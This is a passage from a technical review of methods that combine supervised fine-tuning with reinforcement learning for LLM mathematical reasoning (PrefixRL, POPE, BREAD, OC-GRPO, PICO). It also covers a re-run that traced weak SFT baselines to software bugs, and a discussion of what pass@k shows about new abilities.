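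They also replaced the prefix with a different problem and its full solution. Two of the problems, one about scheduling games in a sports league and one about friendships among 300 people, are both about how many links each point in a network has. The model trained on the league problem with the solved friendship problem placed before it. It then solved the league problem at least once in four attempts 63% of the time, and the friendship problem, on which it had not trained, 60% of the time. With training on the league problem alone, the rate on that problem was 18%, and there was little transfer to the friendship problem. Using an unrelated geometry problem as the prefix gave no such benefit.

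The model had not memorised the friendship solution it was given, since its probability of writing that solution barely changed. The researchers speculate that different texts can put the model into similar internal states, so what it learns after a prefix also affects what it does without one.

### Results at equal compute

The comparisons include the compute spent finding the correct solutions. PrefixRL reached the same training reward as the strongest baseline, SFT on those solutions followed by reinforcement learning, with half the compute. On the original training problems, it finished 45 percentage points higher with Llama and 30 points higher with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Part of the saving comes from shorter rollouts. Three-quarters of the problems include a prefix that the model doesn't need to generate, so it generated less than half as many tokens per batch as in plain reinforcement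 learning.

The gains carried over to new problems. With PrefixRL, single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) rose from 38.2 to 61.3 on AIME 2025 and from 29.2 to 49.4 on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. PrefixRL beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning by 12 points on AIME 2025. *Reuse your FLOPs* also reports that it beat plain reinforcement learning and LUFFY by more than 10 points on held-out benchmarks.

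Two features of the setup limit what we can conclude from the comparison with SFT. First, the baseline's SFT stage used only 1,000 demonstrations, one per problem, while the shared test bed has 46,000. That SFT stage also sharply narrowed the variety of the model's outputs. Second, the Llama model had already been through a large SFT stage before any of these runs, so PrefixRL here is a better second stage for SFT-then-RL.

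Prefixes from another model can work too. Qwen's solutions helped Llama about as much as Llama's own did, and took less computation to collect. Llama's solutions helped Qwen less, perhaps because partial solutions from Llama, the weaker model, contain fewer useful ideas.

### POPE: human solutions and an instruction

*POPE* (privileged on-policy exploration; Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to human-written solutions. Amrith Setlur worked on both methods, so POPE isn't fully independent confirmation of PrefixRL.

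POPE puts the partial solution in the prompt and tells the model to study it, identify the steps already done and complete the solution from there. To choose the prefix, Qu and colleagues tried several evenly spaced lengths on the starting model and kept the shortest that led to at least one correct answer. If none did, they took a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. The prefix stays the same throughout training. Each hard problem appears in the training set twice, once with its prefix and once without.

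They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts. Some runs added 1,000 problems it could already solve some of the time. The table shows percentages of problems solved:

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
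| RL, hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| POPE, hard problems | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| RL, hard and 1,000 easier problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| POPE, hard and 1,000 easier problems | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

POPE helps most when training mixes hard problems with easier ones. Adding easier problems to plain reinforcement learning cut its pass@1 on the hard set from 13.6 to 2.2. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which the model keeps improving on problems that already yield rewards and progress on the rest slows. With POPE, the hard problems yield rewards too, and the score stays at 14.0. But on the same mix, POPE scores almost the same as plain reinforcement learning on AIME 2025 and only about three points higher on HMMT 2025.

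SFT on the human solutions made the model perform worse on both competitions than it did before training. Reinforcement learning after SFT solved virtually no more hard problems than reinforcement learning alone. Human solutions are short and skip steps that the model needs to write out, so they can be useful for the model to read even though they are poor examples to imitate.

Qu and colleagues also tested why the improvement transfers to problems given without the prefix. They changed the instruction to forbid the model from repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning the partial solution in the prefix. The model then did better with the prefix and worse without it. Under the ordinary instruction, the model often restates the given steps in its own words. This restatement is part of the continuation, so the trainer updates the model on it. POPE can therefore train the model on the ideas in the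 human solution, even though it never trains on the human wording.

### BREAD and hint-based methods

The right prefix length changes as the model improves, so *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) searches for it during training instead of fixing it beforehand. If too few rollouts on a problem succeed, the model tries again from the first half of an expert solution. The trainer lengthens the prefix if every continuation fails and shortens it if every one succeeds. The search stops when some continuations succeed and others fail, and that group goes into an ordinary GRPO update with the prefix as context. Each round of the search requires another group of rollouts, but BREAD still matched or beat SFT followed by GRPO and used about 75% less training compute than GRPO alone.

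BREAD's theory includes SFT, which the theorems for UFT and PrefixRL leave out. The theory represents a problem as a walk from position 0 to position $K$. The expert jumps several positions at a time, but the small model can move only one, so it cannot copy the expert's moves. Reinforcement learning from scratch then needs walks of about $K^2$ steps. If the model can start from the expert's $T$ stopping points, working backwards from the last, walks of about $K^2/T$ steps are enough. The theory assumes that SFT fails in this setting, and there is some experimental support for that assumption. SFT on 1,000 solutions by much stronger models lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on MATH from 49.4% to about 42%, and left the 3B model's score almost unchanged.

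Other methods put hints in the prompt, which don't have to be the opening of a solution. QuestA (2025) takes its hints from human solutions, AdaBack (2025) looks for the smallest hint that helps, and StepHint (2025) uses intermediate steps from an expert. *Reuse your FLOPs* objects that such methods need solutions written by a human or a stronger model, while PrefixRL does not.

### Why untrained prefixes did nothing in Prefix-RFT

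When Huang and colleagues masked the prefix in Prefix-RFT, the method lost its whole lead over ordinary reinforcement learning. On that evidence, the benefit comes from imitation. The results for PrefixRL and POPE suggest the opposite, but the experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Prefix-RFT | PrefixRL | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that share the prefix | 1 of 8 | all 8 | all 8 |
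| Training problems | 46,000 of mixed difficulty | 1,000 very hard | 256 very hard |
| Prefix length | 95% at first, 50% on average at the end | 40–80% | shortest that works |
| Author of the solutions | DeepSeek-R1 | usually the model itself | people |
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | models that already reason at length | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |

No experiment has varied these one at a time, so any explanation is conjecture. The most likely explanation seems to be the make-up of the group. PrefixRL compares each continuation with seven others from the same point, so training can favor good continuations over bad ones. Prefix-RFT compares a single continuation with seven attempts from scratch. When nearly every continuation succeeds, as happened within the first 100 steps, training reinforces whatever the model wrote after the prefix, good or bad. If the prefix itself isn't trained on, the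 model learns little from that comparison.

Problem difficulty may also matter, because many problems on the shared test bed already give ordinary reinforcement learning a signal, so a better starting point adds less. The models could also behave differently, since one that often reconsiders its earlier steps will repeat content from the masked prefix in the text it trains on. TRAPO's tests don't fully support either side. Leaving the prefix untrained worked better than training on it with a plain SFT loss, but worse than training on it with a limited SFT loss.

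### Can the model get there by itself?

A model that has learned to finish a solution from a given prefix must still learn to start one. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, point out that masking the prefix doesn't address this, because the remaining tokens still depend on it and it will be missing when people use the model.

In their example, the model can take a shortcut, which always works with the prefix and never without it, or use a robust method, which works with probability $b$ either way. If it takes the shortcut with probability $s$, its expected reward is $s + (1-s)b$ with the prefix and $(1-s)b$ without it. Training only on prefixed problems pushes $s$ to 1, and the model then never solves the original problems.

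Adding original problems doesn't necessarily help. With PrefixRL's mixture of three prefixed problems to one original, the total reward is $3s + 4b(1-s)$, which is still highest at $s = 1$ unless $b$ is above 0.75. This is consistent with PrefixRL's theorem, because the theorem assumes that some model can solve every original problem every time, and no model in the example can. A real model's input also shows whether a prefix is present, so the model might take the shortcut only when there is one. Training on prefixed problems would then neither harm nor improve its performance on the original ones.

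Their method, OC-GRPO, puts the partial solution in the prompt and asks for a full solution. It then changes the importance ratio so that only the denominator includes the prefix:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, \text{prefix}, y_{<t})}$$

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.9 with the prefix and 0.3 without it, the ratio starts at 0.33. The model therefore gets less credit for a correct step that it took only because it had read the prefix.

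For whole solutions, Agrawal and colleagues prove that the correction multiplies successes by $p/q$ on average and failures by $(1-p)/(1-q)$, where $p$ is the success rate without the prefix and $q$ the rate with it. For $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.5$, the factors are 0.02 and 1.98. They also prove that the corrected update equals, on average, the ordinary reinforcement learning update on the original problem. If the model almost never solves that problem, this average update is close to zero. The prefix can make the estimate of the average update less noisy, but it can't make the average itself larger. In practice, the trainer applies the ratio to each token separately and clips it. This departs from the proof and is probably part of the reason the method learns as much as it does.

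Some correction seems necessary once the loss ignores the prefix. Rewards collapsed when the trainer treated the guided solutions as if the model had written them from the original prompt.

The experiments use problems from the MATH dataset that each model had failed in all of 64 attempts, with the reference solutions as demonstrations. The competing methods are re-implementations on the same data. These are average pass@1 scores on three mathematics benchmarks:

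| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.8 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| PrefixRL | 28.4 | 23.4 | 16.4 |
| BREAD | 29.5 | 22.7 | 17.5 |
| POPE | 30.3 | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| OC-GRPO | 31.7 | 25.2 | 19.4 |

On the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all three methods that don't train on the prefix beat GRPO. This model answers concisely, so the result is evidence against the idea that these methods work only for models that reason at length. On the smaller models, PrefixRL and BREAD score slightly below GRPO, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that back-generalization depends on model size. That is plausible but not well established, since POPE stays above GRPO at both sizes and each small-model score comes from a single run.

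About two-thirds of OC-GRPO's lead over GRPO on the 7B model comes from one benchmark, Gaokao 2023, where GRPO's score varied by about three points between runs. The guided prompts also included an instruction not to repeat or paraphrase the partial solution. If the POPE runs used the same prompts, they had nearly the same restriction that weakened transfer in POPE's own test. Written hints were less reliable than prefixes. When Agrawal and colleagues fixed the hints before training, OC-GRPO did no better than GRPO on average, though hints chosen during training still helped.

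Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When All Rollouts Fail*, get around the problem by never showing the prefix to the model in training. In their method, PICO, a second model acts as a teacher and reads the expert solution, while the model being trained (the student) sees only the problem. When all eight rollouts fail, the two write one more solution together:

1. At each position, the trainer lists the student's most likely next tokens and the teacher's, and keeps the tokens on both lists.
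2. The student samples from those, in proportion to its own probabilities.
3. If the shared tokens hold too little of the student's probability, the trainer extends the teacher's list. If that isn't enough, the student chooses alone.
4. If the finished solution is correct, it replaces one of the failed rollouts.

Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher's list contains only the last two. The student then picks between them with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the importance ratio for either token starts at 0.4, the total probability the student originally gave the two. The student might have taken any of the resulting steps unaided, so it doesn't have to learn to reach an unfamiliar starting point. However, PICO can't introduce a step outside the student's own list of likely tokens, and it needs a teacher with the same vocabulary running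 during training.

Joint writing produced a correct solution for up to 80% of the groups in which every rollout had failed. Over six benchmarks, PICO averaged 32.0 on Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 29.8 for LUFFY, 27.9 for GRPO and 25.5 for Prefix-RFT. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the scores were 35.4, 33.6, 31.8 and 31.5, in the same order. Letting the teacher write the extra solution alone removed most of the gain in the 4B model's mathematics scores, so agreement between the two models seems to matter. But Wang and colleagues didn't run PrefixRL or POPE, the methods their objection applies to most directly.

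## A 2026 re-run with corrected baselines

Most of the hybrids described so far beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning in their inventors' own experiments. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues reported that several of those experiments had used faulty SFT runs as the baseline. When they reran the two-stage method on the shared test bed with working software, it scored higher on mathematics than all five hybrids they compared it with: LUFFY, ReLIFT, SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT.

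They traced most of the problem to two bugs in general-purpose SFT software. The bugs lowered the baseline scores but didn't affect the hybrids' scores, because they weren't in the hybrids' own code. Yan and colleagues ran SFT in OpenRLHF, a training framework built on the DeepSpeed library, and Huang and colleagues reused those baseline scores. The ReLIFT paper used another framework that relies on DeepSpeed.

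### Gradients that never reached the optimizer

A batch of long solutions usually doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, so the trainer splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, adds the gradients and makes one update. To save more GPU memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimizer, which turns gradients into updates, in the computer's main memory.

When developers combined these two options, DeepSpeed copied only the first micro-batch's gradient to the optimizer, although the GPU still computed the others. If a batch of 64 demonstrations is split into eight micro-batches of eight, each update uses only eight demonstrations. Over three passes through the test bed's 46,000 demonstrations, the model then learns from about 17,000 examples instead of 138,000, for the same amount of compute.

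When this happens, training doesn't crash. The visible symptom is a gradient norm that is too small, which is easy to overlook without a correct run for comparison. Limozin wrote the fix, DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, and found that the corrected gradient norms matched those from a run that kept the optimizer on the GPU and a run in verl, a separate framework.

DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, a patch meant to correct how the library added up gradients across micro-batches, introduced the bug. A commenter on that patch had already pointed it out. A later patch, *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*, addresses a related case in which DeepSpeed kept only the last of several gradients.

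### An average of averages

The second bug was in OpenRLHF's SFT loss. The loss should be the average over all tokens in a batch, but OpenRLHF averaged within each part of the batch and then averaged those results, which gives a different value when the parts contain different numbers of tokens.

NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL*, the documentation for another framework, warns against the same mistake with an example of two micro-batches, one of 10 tokens and one of 6. The correct average gives every token a weight of 1/16 (0.063). Averaging the two micro-batch averages instead gives each token a weight of 1/20 (0.05) in the longer micro-batch and 1/12 (0.083) in the shorter one.

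The distortion grows with the difference in length between micro-batches. If one has 6,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.4 and another has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, the correct loss is 0.49, but averaging the two averages gives 0.7. Each token in the short micro-batch then counts six times as much as each token in the long one. Giving every solution equal weight can be a deliberate choice, but here the weights depended on how the software happened to divide the batch. Adding up the losses of all the tokens and dividing once by the total number of tokens corrects the error.

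### SFT scores before and after the fixes

Fixing the optimizer bug recovered most of the lost performance on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The loss bug had a smaller effect on performance, though it also made training less stable. With both bugs fixed, SFT in OpenRLHF did about as well as SFT in verl, which averaged 52.2 on mathematics. Yan and colleagues had published an SFT average of 44.1.

SRFT's SFT baseline had a separate problem that repairing the software would not have fixed. Fu and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers did, so each update changed the model much less.

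For the main comparison, Limozin and colleagues ran everything in verl. They ran SFT for three passes through the demonstrations, then reinforcement learning for 500 steps with eight rollouts per problem.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, published by Yan and colleagues | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then RL, published by Yan and colleagues | 48.2 | 44.8 |
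| SFT, then RL, corrected | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT, the best hybrid, as published | 53.2 | 62.5 |

Corrected SFT alone beats the published mathematics averages of LUFFY (50.1) and Prefix-RFT (51.8) and comes within about a point of HPT and SRFT. The two-stage recipe, which adds reinforcement learning, beats SRFT by 3.8 points.

Almost all of the improvement over the old baseline comes from the SFT stage. Reinforcement learning added 4.8 points in the corrected version, only 0.7 more than the 4.1 it added in Yan and colleagues' version.

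The correction is even larger on the general benchmarks. In the original comparison, the two-stage recipe scored 12.5 points below reinforcement learning alone, which made SFT look harmful to general reasoning. The corrected recipe scores above LUFFY's published 57.8 and about level with ReLIFT, at 59.5. After SFT alone, however, the model scored 24.6 on GPQA-Diamond, about chance level, and needed reinforcement learning to recover.

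The gap is much wider on Llama-3.1-8B. These averages cover the five mathematics benchmarks for which every method has a score:

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 78.6 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY (re-run) | 34.6 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT (re-run) | 35.4 | 15.6 |
| SRFT (published) | 40.1 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT (published) | 40.6 | 17.0 |
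| HPT (published) | 47.8 | 21.5 |

SFT alone beats the best hybrid by 12 points, and the full recipe doubles its score. Random variation between runs or details of the evaluation are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

### Fifty steps of reinforcement learning

Researchers who propose hybrid methods often argue that two training stages need more compute than one. Limozin and colleagues therefore tried a shorter second stage on the Qwen model, with 50 steps instead of 500 and a learning rate five times higher. The shorter run averaged 55.6 on mathematics, 1.4 points below the full run and 2.4 above SRFT. It scored 59.2 on the general benchmarks.

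They estimated the compute from the number of tokens. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, and generating those tokens takes another $2ND$, so a demonstration takes $6ND$ and a rollout, which the model must also generate, takes $8ND$. The counts below include repeats. The last row applies the same formula to the full run, with rollouts of about 4,000 tokens.

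| Run | Demonstrations used | Rollouts generated | Operations (×10¹⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 138,000 | 51,200 | 3.6 |
| LUFFY, 500 steps | 64,000 | 448,000 | 6.7 |
| ReLIFT, 500 steps | 8,800 | 512,000 | 8.8 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 138,000 | 512,000 | about 14 |

Reaching the score of 57.0 therefore took about twice as much compute as LUFFY. The short run, which is the fairer comparison, used a little over half as much compute as LUFFY and still beat every hybrid on mathematics. Its advantage in running time may be larger, because generating text one token at a time uses a GPU less efficiently than training on finished text. However, nobody in this comparison tried to speed up the hybrids with a higher learning rate.

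### Why the order might matter

Limozin and colleagues attribute the result to SFT giving reinforcement learning frequent rewards from the start. After SFT, the Llama model began reinforcement learning with an average reward of about 60%. LUFFY and ReLIFT never got above 30% on that model in 500 steps. On Qwen, the reward after SFT started above 80%, a level neither hybrid reached.

The formula for groups with no signal shows why this could matter. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, fewer than 2% of its groups of eight rollouts give no signal, compared with two-thirds if it solves the problem 5% of the time. A hybrid spends most of its compute on rollouts, many of which fail, while it is still teaching the model to solve the problems. The two-stage recipe starts generating rollouts only after the model can solve many of the problems.

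But the two-stage recipe also involves far more imitation. Its SFT stage uses each demonstration three times, with a weight of 1 on every token. LUFFY uses fewer than half as many demonstrations, and no token gets a weight above 0.22. ReLIFT makes only 138 SFT updates, at a fiftieth of the learning rate its inventors used for ordinary SFT. The hybrids may do worse because they learn too little from the demonstrations, regardless of the order of SFT and RL. HPT's result on Llama fits this explanation. HPT gives demonstrations their full SFT weight on problems the model fails, and it is the best hybrid on Llama. The experiments don't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the amount of imitation.

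The extra imitation also affects the model's style. The Qwen model's solutions averaged about 5,000 tokens after SFT, and reinforcement learning shortened them to about 3,700. LUFFY's rollouts averaged about 2,200 tokens during training.

### Limits of the comparison

Limozin and colleagues tested two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, both on mathematics. The setup also suits SFT unusually well, because every problem comes with a correct solution from a much stronger model. The result could differ for programming, larger models or problems without good demonstrations.

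They re-ran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, with one random seed each. The scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT come from the original papers, which used a different prompt format. The prompt can matter a lot for a base model that hasn't learned to answer in a fixed format. But the prompt difference can't explain the gap on Llama, because the re-runs of LUFFY and ReLIFT used the same prompt as the corrected baseline and scored even lower than the published hybrids.

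The evidence that the HPT and ReLIFT baselines were faulty is partly circumstantial. The exact SFT configuration for ReLIFT hasn't been released, and Lv and colleagues don't describe the one for HPT in detail. Limozin and colleagues assume that both baselines had the same faults.

SRFT's 62.5 on the general benchmarks remains the highest score in the comparison, 2.6 points above the corrected recipe.

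The re-run's largest gap is that it started no hybrid from a well-trained SFT checkpoint. Limozin and colleagues note that a hybrid stage might still help after proper SFT. PrefixRL improved models that had already been through SFT, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously. The re-run is therefore evidence against replacing the SFT stage with a hybrid, but it doesn't show whether a hybrid could improve the stage that follows SFT.

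### One method, several scores

The hybrids' own scores vary a good deal from paper to paper, even on the same base model, training problems and six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Published by its inventors | Measured by Lv and colleagues | Measured by Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | not tested | 44.3 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 44.2 | not tested |

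LUFFY's score holds up well in the re-run, but SRFT's falls by nine points and Prefix-RFT's by 7.5. These drops are larger than the leads of one to three points that the hybrids' inventors typically claim over one another, so any ranking of the hybrids is unreliable. Differences in implementation may explain part of the drops, but a method is also harder to use if its score depends so heavily on who implements it.

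For the three hybrids they didn't re-run, Limozin and colleagues used the published scores, which are the highest available for SRFT and Prefix-RFT. This makes their conclusion more cautious. If SRFT's true score is 44.2, the best hybrid is HPT at 52.7, and the corrected recipe's lead grows from 3.8 points to 4.3.

The old baselines are still in use. When Zhong and colleagues introduced MOER in October 2026, six months after the correction, they listed 44.1 for SFT and 48.2 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Both match the averages Yan and colleagues published, and the paper doesn't cite the re-run. MOER scores 49.1, which is above both baselines but 3.1 points below corrected SFT alone. Differences in evaluation could explain some of that gap, but probably not the 7.9 points between MOER and the corrected two-stage recipe.

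The bugs could also have affected SFT experiments without hybrids. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on multilingual preference training, checks its own training software for both bugs and explains why neither affected its results.

### Evidence from other experiments

A separate group had reached a similar conclusion before the bugs became known. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two-stage recipe with LUFFY, SRFT, HPT and, in a later version of the paper, Prefix-RFT. They used up to 889,000 demonstrations for SFT and about 37,000 problems for the hybrids.

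On Llama-3.2-3B, these were the highest mathematics scores each method reached, with reinforcement learning limited to 200 steps:

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B | Score |
|---|---|
| RL alone | 3.0 |
| LUFFY | 8.5 |
| HPT | 12.2 |
| SFT on 1,000 demonstrations | 24.2 |
| SFT on 889,000 demonstrations | 67.7 |
| SFT on 889,000 demonstrations, then RL | 68.7 |

The re-run on Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern. The SFT model's much larger dataset can't fully explain its higher score, because SFT on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations scored twice as high as HPT. Ding and colleagues also report that training the hybrids on the full dataset made them worse.

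The gap was smaller on Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that starts out much better at mathematics. SFT reached 76.9, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached 78.1. Ding and colleagues fitted curves to the other methods' progress to estimate how well they would score with unlimited compute. The curves levelled off at 74.3 for reinforcement learning alone and 72.7 for LUFFY. These scores aren't comparable with those from the shared test bed, since about 60% of the test problems here are school word problems from GSM8K.

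SFT on the large dataset improved slowly. With about as much compute as Limozin and colleagues used for their whole SFT stage, SFT reached 69.8, while reinforcement learning, LUFFY and Prefix-RFT all reached about 71.5. Training SFT until it stopped improving took roughly 40 times as much compute. SFT on the set of 1,000 demonstrations, however, reached 74.1 with about a tenth of the compute that the other methods needed to reach 71.5.

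Ding and colleagues also tested hybrids starting from a fully trained SFT checkpoint, which the 2026 re-run did not do. Ordinary reinforcement learning did best from that checkpoint, and SRFT failed to train stably. This is some evidence against adding a hybrid stage after SFT, but the experiment covered only one checkpoint and didn't include PrefixRL or POPE, which were designed for problems that a trained model still can't solve.

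The results also suggest that the shared test bed favours hybrids. HPT learned faster and did better than the other reinforcement learning methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the test bed's base model, but did worse than plain GRPO on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

One result since the correction favours combining the signals. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tested a method that computes two updates from the same parameters at every step, one from rollouts and one from a separate batch of demonstrations, and averages them. The researchers applied it to models from different points in pretraining. Among recipes with one demonstration per problem, it had the highest pass@32 at every point tested, ahead of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It also avoided the loss of general ability that they usually saw after a separate SFT stage.

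This doesn't contradict the re-run, which measured average accuracy over single attempts. The starting models were also less fully trained. But the result shows that the two-stage recipe isn't best for every model and measure.

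## Whether hybrids teach new abilities, and what they cost

A model's average accuracy can rise because it learns to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or because it more reliably solves problems it already solved sometimes. The difference matters for hybrids because rollouts alone can only reinforce what the model already writes, and demonstrations are supposed to add solutions it wouldn't write on its own. Researchers try to tell the two apart with pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts, with $k$ in the hundreds or thousands.

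### What pass@k measures at large k

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, called pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. If $p$ is 0.001, pass@1 is 0.1% and pass@2048 is 87%. Training that raises $p$ to 0.5 adds 50 points to pass@1 but only 13 to pass@2048. If $p$ instead starts at one in a million and training raises it to 0.01, pass@1 gains one point, while pass@2048 goes from 0.2% to practically 100%. At large $k$, pass@k therefore mostly reflects problems that go from almost never solved to sometimes solved, rather than gains in reliability.

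In practice, researchers sample $n$ solutions to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random $k$ of them include a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to reinforcement learning without demonstrations. The trained models scored higher at $k=1$, but their base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve almost every problem the trained model could solve.

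Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the loss to problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Many groups of rollouts on these problems contain no success and give no signal. Updates from other problems keep changing the same parameters, so the model can lose the rare solution before training reinforces it. To prevent this, Zhou samples eight attempts at each problem from a frozen copy of the base model. If all eight fail, a penalty on drift from the base model replaces the reward loss for that problem. Over three training seeds, this improved on GRPO at both $k=1$ and large $k$. HPT and ReLIFT use a demonstration under nearly the same condition, which can also supply a solution that the base model lacks.

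### Lucky answers

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have an expected pass@64 of 6% and an expected pass@2048 of 87%. Language models don't guess evenly over all thousand numbers, but lucky guesses could still account for part of a high pass@2048.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes this objection to tests with numerical answers and proposes Cover@τ, a measure that counts a problem as solved only if at least a fraction τ of the attempts are correct. With τ set to 1%, the random guesser would score close to zero.

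Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. By this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning, outperformed its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, at every $k$ up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had also tested a DAPO-trained 32B model, but they graded only final answers, and the base model overtook it as $k$ increased. Whether the trained model stays ahead can therefore depend on how attempts are graded. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to grade the reasoning, with some manual checks, and such a grader will make mistakes.

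Guessing probably isn't the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to AIME 2024 problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. They found at least one solution with sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge for the base model, and for four of six for the trained model. The base model also caught up on programming tasks, where a program has to pass a set of tests and is very unlikely to do so by luck.

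### Conflicting results for hybrids

Three groups have published pass@k curves for hybrid methods or for training from prefixes, under rather different conditions:

| | Huang and colleagues | Lv and colleagues | *Reuse your FLOPs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Prefix-RFT | HPT | PrefixRL |
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on long reasoning |
| Training problems | 46,000, mixed | 46,000, mixed | 1,000, very hard |
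| Tests | AIME 2024 and 2025 | AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC | AIME 2025, HMMT 2025, IMO-AnswerBench |
| Largest $k$ | 2,048 | 1,024 | 64 |
| SFT baseline | Checkpoint released with LUFFY | Their own run | The model's own 1,000 solutions |

Huang and colleagues give the fullest figures:

| Model | AIME 2024: $k=1$ | $k=64$ | $k=2{,}048$ | AIME 2025: $k=1$ | $k=64$ | $k=2{,}048$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
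| Base | 15.2 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 7.1 | 41.6 | 70.0 |
| SFT | 25.1 | 69.7 | 76.7 | 22.7 | 53.7 | 66.7 |
| RL alone | 27.3 | 64.6 | 90.0 | 12.2 | 48.3 | 70.0 |
| LUFFY | 28.5 | 71.6 | 90.0 | 21.4 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Prefix-RFT | 31.2 | 72.6 | 96.7 | 26.0 | 56.8 | 76.7 |

The Prefix-RFT paper reports that the method raises pass@2048 by 6.67 points over the base model in both years of AIME. However, its figures show a gain of 10 points for AIME 2024, and 6.67 is the lead over LUFFY and reinforcement learning alone. Each year has 30 problems, so 6.67 points is two problems. With exactly 2,048 sampled solutions per problem, one correct answer is enough to count a problem as solved. A second round of sampling could easily change the result for two problems, so this is weak evidence that Prefix-RFT extends what the model can do. The lead at smaller $k$ is more reliable.

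The drop after SFT is just as small, at three problems in 2024 and one in 2025. It is also less reliable because the SFT checkpoint comes from the LUFFY paper, whose SFT runs used software that Limozin and colleagues found to be faulty. Nobody has published a curve up to 2,048 attempts for the corrected SFT model, or for that model after reinforcement learning.

Lv and colleagues report the opposite order at large $k$. In their curves, methods that include SFT finish above pure reinforcement learning, and HPT is highest at 1,024 attempts. The two papers partly agree, since in Huang and colleagues' figures SFT also beats reinforcement learning in both years from $k=4$ to $k=128$, then falls behind in both from 256 onwards. Lv and colleagues' SFT run may have the same bugs as LUFFY's faulty baseline, since their single-attempt averages are about the same. If so, fixing the bugs would probably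 strengthen Lv and colleagues' finding that SFT beats reinforcement learning, but it could shrink HPT's lead over SFT.

The best evidence that imitation can add abilities comes from outside these comparisons. Yue and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made from the same base model by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It scored well above the base model at every $k$ they tested. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, many times more than the shared test bed contains, so the amount of data may explain why this result differs from Huang and colleagues'.

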